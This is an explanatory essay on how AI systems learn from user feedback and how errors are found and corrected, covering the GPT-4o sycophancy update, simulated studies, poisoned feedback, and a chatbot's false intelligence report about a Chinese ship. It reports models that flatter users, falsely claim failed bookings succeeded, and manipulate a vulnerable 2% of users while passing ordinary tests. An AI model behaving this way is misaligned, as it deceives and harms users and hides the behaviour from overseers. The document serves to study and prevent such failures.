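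Kongsilp also tested a simulated shop where customers knew whether the agent had bought the right product. When the agent learned from true outcomes, its score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week. Learning from customers' reactions was riskier. One version of the model that read the reactions counted it as approval when customers politely thanked the agent for trying, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version, which ignored unclear reactions, kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. Although few of their lessons were failures, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp couldn't explain why.

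Letting the agent judge its own work didn't solve the problem either. In year-long runs, its score peaked at 52 after about six days and ended at 5. All these results come from very small models and simulated customers, and larger models may be harder to damage. The shopping agent also learned little besides how to complete a purchase.

The translation office could have the same problem. Operators approve 9,840 outputs a week, of which 40 are wrong, so 99.6% of their approvals are correct. But if no operator reads the dialect, they will approve all 30 dialect letters in which the model mistranslates "postponed" as "cancelled". Training on those approvals would then teach the model to keep making the mistake.

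### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also reward answers for reasons other than quality. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

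Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main reward / user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Changing the weights makes the flattering answer win, although neither answer's separate scores have changed.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

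The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem that reward caused.

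Later evidence suggests that the conflict between approval and users' interests isn't limited to one update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it. The study can't show that every such rating was mistaken, since some people may want to defer to a model.

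### Models that learn to manipulate their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed a more extreme form of the problem in simulations five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from language models simulating users.

In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

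In another experiment, users talked to the model as a therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and some gave it good ratings if it encouraged the urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

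Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios to reward manipulation, and acknowledge that one scenario was unrealistic. Later events support parts of their argument. GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update that rewarded approval from real users, and Composer exploited loopholes during live use. However, neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are more encouraging because they trained on real users' messages and most benchmark scores rose or stayed the same. But those benchmarks mainly measure general quality and ability, and weren't designed to detect a model that behaves badly with only 2% of users.

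### When only some outputs are reviewed

The developer knows whether an output was right only if somebody chose to review it. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. If the reviewed outputs are unrepresentative, even perfectly accurate reviewers can give a misleading picture.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and its checks flag 200 as doubtful. Operators review all 200 and a random 40 of the other 800.

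| | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 62 | 100 |

The raw error rate among reviewed outputs is 62/240, or 26%. But each unflagged output in the sample represents 20 outputs, so the two errors found there represent about 40. Adding the other 60 errors gives an estimated total of 100, or 10% of all outputs. This method, Horvitz–Thompson estimation, counts each observed error as 1 divided by the probability of reviewing that output.

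The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two errors. The 95% range for the total is about 65 to 195. If operators reviewed 200 unflagged outputs and found ten errors, the estimate would still be 100, but the range would narrow to about 80 to 130.

Selective labels also distort training. About 40% of the tool's errors are in unflagged outputs, but only two of the 62 errors that the developer can learn from come from those outputs. Reviewing more unflagged outputs is safer than giving these two examples 20 times the usual weight, because the extra weight might make the model learn their peculiarities.

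### Loops that confirm themselves

The problem gets worse if the results of past reviews determine what people review next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using a mathematical model of software that directs police patrols.

In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, and chooses between them each day with probabilities that match each area's share of recorded crimes. The officer can record a crime only in the area he visits. Suppose he has a 10% chance of finding one on a visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. If B has 60% of the records, the expected numbers of new records per day are:

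- Area A: 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040
- Area B: 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066

Area B gets 62% of the new records, which raises its share and sends the officer there more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that he eventually spends all his time in B, although the two areas have almost the same amount of crime. Even if the crime rates are exactly equal, the records don't reliably show this, because the final split depends on the initial records and on chance.

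Residents' crime reports provide evidence from places without patrols, but in the model they only reduce the error. The software can correct it by giving less weight to crimes found where the officer was more likely to be. If he visits A 90% of the time and B 10%, the software could discard 90% of the crimes he finds in A and 10% of those he finds in B. If the crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute the same number of records. This method worked in simulations based on data from Oakland, but it assumes that the officer discovers crimes in each area at the true rate.

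An AI developer can create a similar loop by mostly sending reviewers the types of documents in which they found errors before. Reviewers who start with contracts will find errors in contracts and then receive more contracts. The office may have no recorded errors in dialect letters only because nobody who knows the dialect has checked one.

### Poisoned feedback

Poisoned feedback is false feedback that someone gives deliberately to change what a model learns. For example, a company might use many accounts to approve answers that favour its products. Even someone with no access to the model's code or weights may be able to do this, because users' ratings influence what it learns.

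Rare subjects are especially vulnerable to false corrections. Forty false ones would be a small part of a year's 2,000 corrections but could outnumber the genuine ones for a particular dialect word. The model's overall accuracy would barely change, so an ordinary test might not reveal the damage. Williams and colleagues warn that users could also train a model to behave harmfully only with people who match a certain profile.

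Removing suspicious data before training can help. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) simulates feedback in which the share of poisoned examples rises from 15% to 25% and then 40%. It reports that having an agent select the training data worked better than retraining on all of it. In practice, the developer won't know which examples are poisoned, and attackers may make theirs look like ordinary feedback.

The developer can limit how much any one account influences training, and require a second source before accepting a correction that changes a word's meaning. It should also record where each example came from, so that if it later discovers an attack, it can remove the attacker's examples and retrain from a version of the model that never learned from them.

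### Checks that don't depend on approval

Random audits address selective labels and self-confirming loops. An auditor picks outputs at random, whether or not anyone flagged, approved or complained about them, and has someone who can judge them check them. When errors are rare, finding each one takes many checks. In the worked example, 40 errors remain in 10,000 outputs, so an audit of 200 outputs a week would find fewer than one error a week on average. The office could audit a larger share of rare document types, including every dialect letter, and weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, as in the earlier table.

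Recording later outcomes helps when people approve things that turn out badly. Copilot's developers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and its new model scored 20% higher on that measure. Similarly, the translation office could record whether patients arrived at the right time, which is more informative than whether an operator approved the letter.

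The causes of delayed outcomes are harder to identify. For example, a patient may miss an appointment because of a late bus, even if its details were translated correctly. Williams and colleagues also warn that rewarding long-term results could give a model an incentive to manipulate people over longer periods, though their experiments with longer conversations were too unstable to show this.

Expert weighting gives more influence to people who have proved reliable on audited cases. Suppose a dialect word means either "cancelled" or "postponed", and both are equally likely beforehand. If reviewers make mistakes independently, someone who is right with probability *a* should get a weight of

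ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

A translator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and an operator who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If three such operators choose "cancelled" and the translator chooses "postponed", "postponed" wins by 2.94 to 2.54 and has about a 60% probability of being correct. A simple majority vote would choose "cancelled". The developer should measure reliability separately for each subject, because an expert in contracts may know nothing about the dialect. If all three operators consulted the same faulty glossary, their answers should count for even less.

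Held-out tests, which the developer never uses for training, can show whether feedback has made the model worse. Their correct answers must come from a source other than user approval, and they should cover behaviour that users might reward by mistake. A test of average behaviour can still miss harm to a small group. To check for such harm, the developer can send the model the same request with different descriptions of the user, such as confident or easily persuaded, and compare the advice.

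## Intelligence analysis, where the truth is known late or never

Intelligence analysts can rarely check their conclusions as easily as the translation office, which can phone the clinic to find out whether an appointment was cancelled or postponed. Analysts use intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' accounts and public records to work out what other governments and armed groups are doing or planning, and commanders may use force because of what the analysts write. Detecting, reporting and repairing errors all depend on somebody learning that an output was wrong, which in intelligence work can take years or never happen.

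### Why the truth is hard to learn

Analysts often watch for rare events, such as a surprise attack or a shipment of nuclear components. Tools for detecting these events raise mostly false alarms and are hard to test. If only ten such shipments are known and a tool detects nine, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The people under observation also try to mislead the analyst. A tool can translate a forged letter perfectly and still lead its user to a false conclusion. Deception is especially effective when one false story reaches the analyst by several routes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and that a source is four times as likely to report them if they are aboard than if they are not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 39%. If all three reports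 trace back to one informant, they multiply the odds by only 4, and the probability is about 4%. A chatbot that doesn't track where each claim came from could easily treat one informant's story as three independent reports.

Secrecy keeps the people who would normally complain about an error from seeing it. A patient who gets a wrong letter may phone the clinic, but a ship's owner never sees the intelligence report about the ship. The analyst can't ask the owner about the cargo either, because the question might reveal that somebody is reading the owner's messages.

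Many judgments are never tested. Suppose an office makes 1,000 judgments in a year and eventually learns the truth about 200, of which 180 were right. Its accuracy on those 200 is 90%, but its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anything from 18% to 98%, depending on the other 800. The 200 are also unlikely to be typical, which is the problem of selective labels again.

Acting on a judgment can remove the evidence that would show whether it was right. If a government warns of an attack and moves troops to the border, and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, or the response may have deterred the attack.

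### Four roles for AI

Intelligence agencies want AI largely because they collect more data than people can examine. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, who then ran the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, estimated that examining 20 years of commercial satellite images by hand would take eight million analysts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study for the US research organisation RAND, quotes this estimate. It sorts AI systems by what happens to their output, because that determines how serious an error is. The examples in the table come from the study, and the last column follows from them.

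| Role | Example | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation support | A tool that tracks which national priorities the agencies' reports cover | Managers believe that a neglected subject is well covered |
| Automated analysis | A tool that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted calls | A false statement enters an analyst's evidence |
| Information prioritisation | A tool that recommends reports to analysts | An analyst reads a useless report or misses a useful one |
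| Collection support | A tool that uses intercepted signals to decide what to photograph | A satellite photographs the wrong place |

Ish and colleagues could estimate the effect of errors in two roles, prioritisation and collection support, without first settling how much intelligence contributes to national security. For the other two roles, they could derive only minimum standards.

They also object to the common test of whether a system performs as well as a person. At best the test gives a minimum, and it doesn't show how much value the system adds. For example, a tool that translates intercepted calls worse than a linguist can still be useful if no linguist would have heard most of the calls.

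A system's reliability also affects what analysts should conclude when it finds nothing. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that a missile site exists, and that the site would appear in the satellite images if it did. A machine that never raises false alarms searches the images and reports no site. If it finds 90% of such sites, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 9%. If it finds only half of them, the probability falls to 33%. An analyst who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much to lower the probability.

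### Why the less accurate system can find more

Ish and colleagues built a mathematical model of systems that prioritise information. Such a system can err by recommending a useless report, which wastes an analyst's time, or by passing over a useful one. Managers can measure the wasted time, but nobody can defensibly put a value on the loss of a useful report. The model therefore leaves that value out and calculates how much useful material analysts will miss for a given amount of reading.

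A simple version needs three numbers. Let *c* be the share of all reports that analysts have time to read, *q* the share that the system flags, and *t* the share of useful reports that it flags. Analysts read flagged reports first, in random order. If they can't get through all of them (*c* is less than *q*), the share of useful reports they find is

*t* × *c*/*q*

If they finish the flagged reports and spend the remaining time on a random selection of the others, the share is

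*t* + (1 − *t*) × (*c* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the result from 1 gives the residual risk, which is the chance that analysts miss any particular useful report.

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a day and 100 of them are useful. An agency has to choose between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reports flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Useless reports flagged, out of 9,900 | 99 | 891 |
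| Accuracy | 98.6% | 91.0% |
| Useful reports found if analysts read 150 | 57 | 14 |
| Useful reports found if analysts read 1,000 | 63 | 90 |

System A is more accurate and much better for a small team. But a team that can read more than about 680 reports finds more useful ones with System B, even though B makes over six times as many errors. Accuracy is a poor guide because useful reports are rare. A system that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, and its users would have to read reports at random.

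If each report takes five minutes to read, reading 1,000 a day instead of 150 takes about 71 more hours of work, or roughly nine more analysts. With B in place of A, those analysts would find 33 additional useful reports. Managers can use the model to estimate what nine more salaries would buy, but not to determine whether it is worth the money.

Most systems give each report a score and flag those above a threshold, which an agency can adjust. Ish and colleagues show that under most conditions the best threshold flags exactly as many reports as analysts can read. If it flags more, analysts choose at random between strong and weak recommendations. If it flags fewer, they spend their spare time on reports with no guidance from the system. An agency that loses half its analysts should therefore raise the threshold, even if the system hasn't changed. This is one reason Ish and colleagues recommend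 regularly re-evaluating and retuning systems.

The model suits intelligence work because an analyst can often judge whether a report was useful just by reading it, long before anyone knows whether its claims were true. But analysts only judge the reports they read, so an agency also needs them to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. The model treats all useful reports as equally valuable, although one may concern a nuclear shipment and another a new harbour master. The study also assumes that nobody attacks the system, but an enemy who learned what the system ignores could write messages that it would not flag.

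### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how this report set off preparations to intercept the ship. The story relies on four unnamed sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). No official account has confirmed it.

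The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

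Commanders treated the report as regular intelligence and prepared to board the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

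The table follows the error from one step to the next.

| Step | Possible safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | A warning that the answer is uncertain | Unknown |
| The analyst accepts the answer | Comparison with the manifest and the intercepts | Absent or failed |
| AI turns the findings into a report | A label disclosing the use of AI | Apparently absent |
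| The report goes out | Review by a second person | Unknown, but any review failed |
| Commanders prepare a boarding | Confirmation from a separate source | Absent or failed |
| Officials re-examine the evidence | Review before the use of force | Worked, very late |
| Commanders cancel the boarding | Authority to stop | Worked |
| The military deals with the false report | Recall of the report and notice to the developer | Unknown |

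The second use of AI probably made the error harder to notice. It gave the chatbot's conclusion the layout of a report researched by an analyst, which readers normally take as a sign that somebody has checked the evidence, although formatting a claim does not test whether it is true. The commanders' trust may therefore have been reasonable, but the analyst had the manifest and was better placed to find the mistake.

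The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the analyst didn't detect the error, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* treats this as unclear. It adds that nothing is known about which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

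The reason officials took a second look also matters, though it isn't clear from the published accounts. If the military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a ship, that safeguard worked and the earlier ones need repair. If someone just happened to be curious, the next false report may get through.

In terms of faults and failures, the boarding was a near miss, but the report was a failure because the intelligence service delivered it to its users. Officials found the error only because the report was about to lead to an operation. A false report that just confirmed what its readers already believed would probably have stayed in the files.

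One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Several said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. These are impressions from people who chose to talk to a reporter, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. Another source said the report had "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done, though a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.

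### Project Maven and feedback from the field

The Pentagon has some experience of quickly correcting AI that is already in use. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used image-recognition models to find objects such as vehicles and people in drone video. Its teams retrained the models after deploying them, because the terrain and objects in the field differed from those in the training footage.

Analysts could correct Maven's models quickly because they could see the right answer in the video. If a model labels a bush as a truck, an analyst watching the same video can correct the label and supply a new training example within seconds. But the analyst can't see whether a real truck is carrying weapons or vegetables. Maven's early success with retraining is therefore weak evidence that agencies can correct a chatbot's conclusions about cargo or intentions in the same way.

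Maven now does more than label video. According to RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, planners can generate target lists from Maven's database, in part with AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude. When the Iran war began, planners had thousands of possible targets to choose from, and it is unclear whether anyone verified each one. Little is publicly known about how corrections get back into the system.

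On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The building had once belonged to a military base. US Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that its intelligence maps didn't show that the building had been converted to civilian use long before the strike.

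Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. The Arms Control Association calls its role unclear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

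On any of these accounts, the fault was an outdated record, and retraining a model wouldn't have fixed it. Someone had to correct the record and take the school off every list planners had already made from it. If the note existed, someone had already noticed the error, but the correction didn't reach the people choosing targets.

### What analysts have to show, and how they withdraw a report

US intelligence agencies had rules for catching weak analysis long before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets standards for analytic reports. Among other things, it asks analysts to:

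- describe how good and how credible their sources are,
- explain how uncertain they are and why,
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments,
- consider alternative explanations, and
- point out when a judgment has changed.

The directive also ties words to probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. This makes calibration measurable in principle for judgments whose outcomes become known. If the events that analysts call "likely" happen 40% of the time, the analysts are overconfident.

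A companion directive, ICD 206, requires reports to cite their sources. In the ship case, the two directives would have required the analyst to cite the intelligence behind the claim, rate its credibility and consider what else the cargo could be. A chatbot can write plausible sentences to meet each requirement, so a report can look compliant even if nobody has done the work. A reviewer has to open the cited sources and check whether they support the claim.

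When an agency learns that a report is false, it can send a correction or recall notice to the original recipients. Analysts who relied on the report are then supposed to revise their own work, but this step is usually the weakest. In May 2002, the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi defector had fabricated his information. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless used the man's claims about mobile biological laboratories in his speech to the United Nations.

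Citations make a recall easier, because an agency can search for every product that cites the false report. But AI tools can use a report without citing it. Suppose a chatbot reads the ship report and mentions nuclear smuggling in a summary of Chinese trade, with no citation. The agency's search won't find that summary. The report may also remain in the collection of documents that the chatbot searches and turn up in new answers after the recall. To withdraw it fully, the agency would have to remove it from that collection and use the chatbot's logs to find the answers that drew on it.

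### The rules for US agencies

Three texts set most of the public rules on AI errors in US intelligence.

| Text | Main demand concerning errors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code | The Director of National Intelligence must set minimum guidelines for evaluating models | In force |
| ICD 505, January 2025 | Agencies must collect feedback, respond to inaccurate outputs, audit their systems and keep testing them | Relies partly on a memorandum that the president has since rescinded |
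| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | In force, with detailed rules to follow |

The U.S. Code's *Title 50* required the director to establish AI policies by December 2024 and review them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating models, "such as by" specifying when agencies must monitor a model continuously and when they must retrain or retire it. The words "such as" leave the director some freedom, so the law doesn't strictly require continuous monitoring of every model. The guidelines must also cover tracking other systems that depend on a model, since retraining it could affect them.

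ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive known as ICD 505, comes closest to a full feedback loop. ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each agency has to:

- tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance,
- receive and respond to that feedback, and correct poor performance where needed,
- audit its systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance, and
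- warn the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days before an expected change that could seriously harm another agency's work.

Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings, and they remain responsible for any analysis based on them. Agencies must, as far as practicable, keep a trail from a system's input data to its output, which would help with recalls. They must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless this would endanger operations, sources or security.

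A watermark on the ship report might have prompted someone to check it sooner. But ICD 505 may not have applied to the analyst. It covers the intelligence community as defined by law. That definition doesn't name the military's combatant commands, such as Special Operations Command, though officials can add other bodies. ICD 505 also largely exempts free public chatbots that an agency uses lawfully and without modification.

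On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders agencies to adopt AI faster, in line with the principles of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in 2024, and its "associated guidance". ICD 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices and impact assessments from NSM-25 and a companion framework, so those parts now refer to documents that no longer apply. NSPM-11 doesn't mention ICD 505, and the directive's provisions on feedback, audits and labels don't depend on NSM-25, so they presumably stand until ODNI updates them. Section 3334m is a statute, so a memorandum can't repeal it.

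NSPM-11 set deadlines for more detailed rules. Agencies had until 3 September to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They had until 3 October to produce standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Outsiders may not be able to tell how well agencies have met these deadlines, because one required document is a classified annex and the testing methods may be partly classified too.

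NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, but the unclassified orders never use the term. The definition would also fit the ship case badly, because a chatbot that makes an occasional false claim may be performing as it always has. "Controllability", which agencies have to ensure, is more relevant. It means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but agencies can't monitor an outcome that nobody knows.

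Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects analysts from unannounced updates, which can introduce errors they haven't learned to look for. But it also prevents a company that finds a dangerous fault from withdrawing its model or sending out a fix on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The government would first have to approve the change, and do so quickly.

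### Errors that developers can't see

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements that let companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft deploy AI on its classified networks (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The people who could fix such a model mostly work outside those networks. In the ship case, a usable error report would have to include secret intercepts, and explaining the mistake might reveal what else the government knew about the cargo.

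Under ICD 505, if an AI system could reveal classified data it has processed, its outputs normally take the highest classification of any of that data. Even a harmless reply about tide tables could be classified as highly as the most sensitive intercept the system has processed, unless staff have grounds to mark it differently. The rule prevents leaks, but it also stops an analyst from copying a wrong answer into an email to the developer.

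An agency has a few ways round this:

- It can give some of the company's engineers security clearances and let them work on the classified network. They can then see the actual error, but there are few such engineers.
- It can report only the type of error, such as "misidentified industrial parts in a cargo list". This is safe, but the developer may be unable to reproduce the problem.
- It can write an unclassified imitation. An analyst could invent a manifest with similar ambiguous parts and see whether the model makes the same mistake. If it does, the developer gets a case it can reproduce, test and keep.

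The imitation is often the most useful of these, though it takes an analyst's time and must not reveal the original. It works less well if the error arose from an unusual combination of secret sources that no invented document can reproduce.

Secrecy also limits what agencies tell each other. If one agency discovers that a model confuses two kinds of valve, another may use the same model for months without hearing of it. Allies have the same problem. SCSP's *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, proposes that the United States and Australia share findings from AI testing and agree on analytic standards for using AI. Test results are easier to share than live errors because testers can use invented documents. The report also calls for new tradecraft standards and clear rules on which tasks people remain responsible for. These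 are recommendations, so they don't show what the two governments do now.

### Whether to field first or test first

The American debate over these tools is largely about speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove bureaucratic barriers and give AI tools to the whole department. More than 1.3 million of its staff used the GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar.

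The case for fielding AI quickly is stronger than the ship story suggests. Delay causes errors too, but they go unnoticed, because an analyst who never reaches the one important intercept among 10,000 doesn't know what she missed. Slow approval can leave staff with old models while the public uses better ones, a gap that NSPM-11 orders agencies to close. The Maritime Executive notes that older and cheaper chatbots are more likely to make things up. Real use also exposes problems that testing misses, as Maven's teams found when they used their models on unfamiliar terrain. Rivals such as China may field their systems without waiting.

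Critics reply that no one can correct an error without knowing about it. After CNN's story, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They cited the ship and the Minab strike, and argued that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. The privacy group EPIC also complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law.

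The senators also want tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No standard can guarantee that, and analysts without AI make mistakes too. It would be more useful to ask how many errors analysts would find with and without AI, and when they would find them.

Suppose a tool introduces a serious falsehood into one report in 1,000, and officials eventually discover one in 20 of these falsehoods. After 10,000 reports, about ten will contain a serious falsehood, and there is only a 40% chance that officials will have discovered any of them. An agency that relies on correcting errors as they are discovered would probably still believe that the tool was sound. Testing the tool before use, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, takes about 3,000 cases with known answers and no serious errors among them. For rare events such as nuclear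 smuggling, there aren't that many real cases, and invented ones may be easier.

Neither approach therefore works for every use, and RAND's focus on the next step is a better guide than a general preference for speed or caution. An agency can quickly introduce a tool that recommends reports, because a bad recommendation usually wastes only a few minutes and the analyst notices it. The agency should still check a sample of the reports the tool passes over. A tool whose conclusions may send armed people onto a foreign ship needs a check before anyone acts, however well it performed in tests.

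That check need not slow down other work. Officials found the error about the ship by going back to the evidence behind the report. The military could require someone other than the author to do this before it distributes any report that could trigger the use of force. In an emergency, commanders may have to act before the check is complete, but they would know that nobody had confirmed the report.
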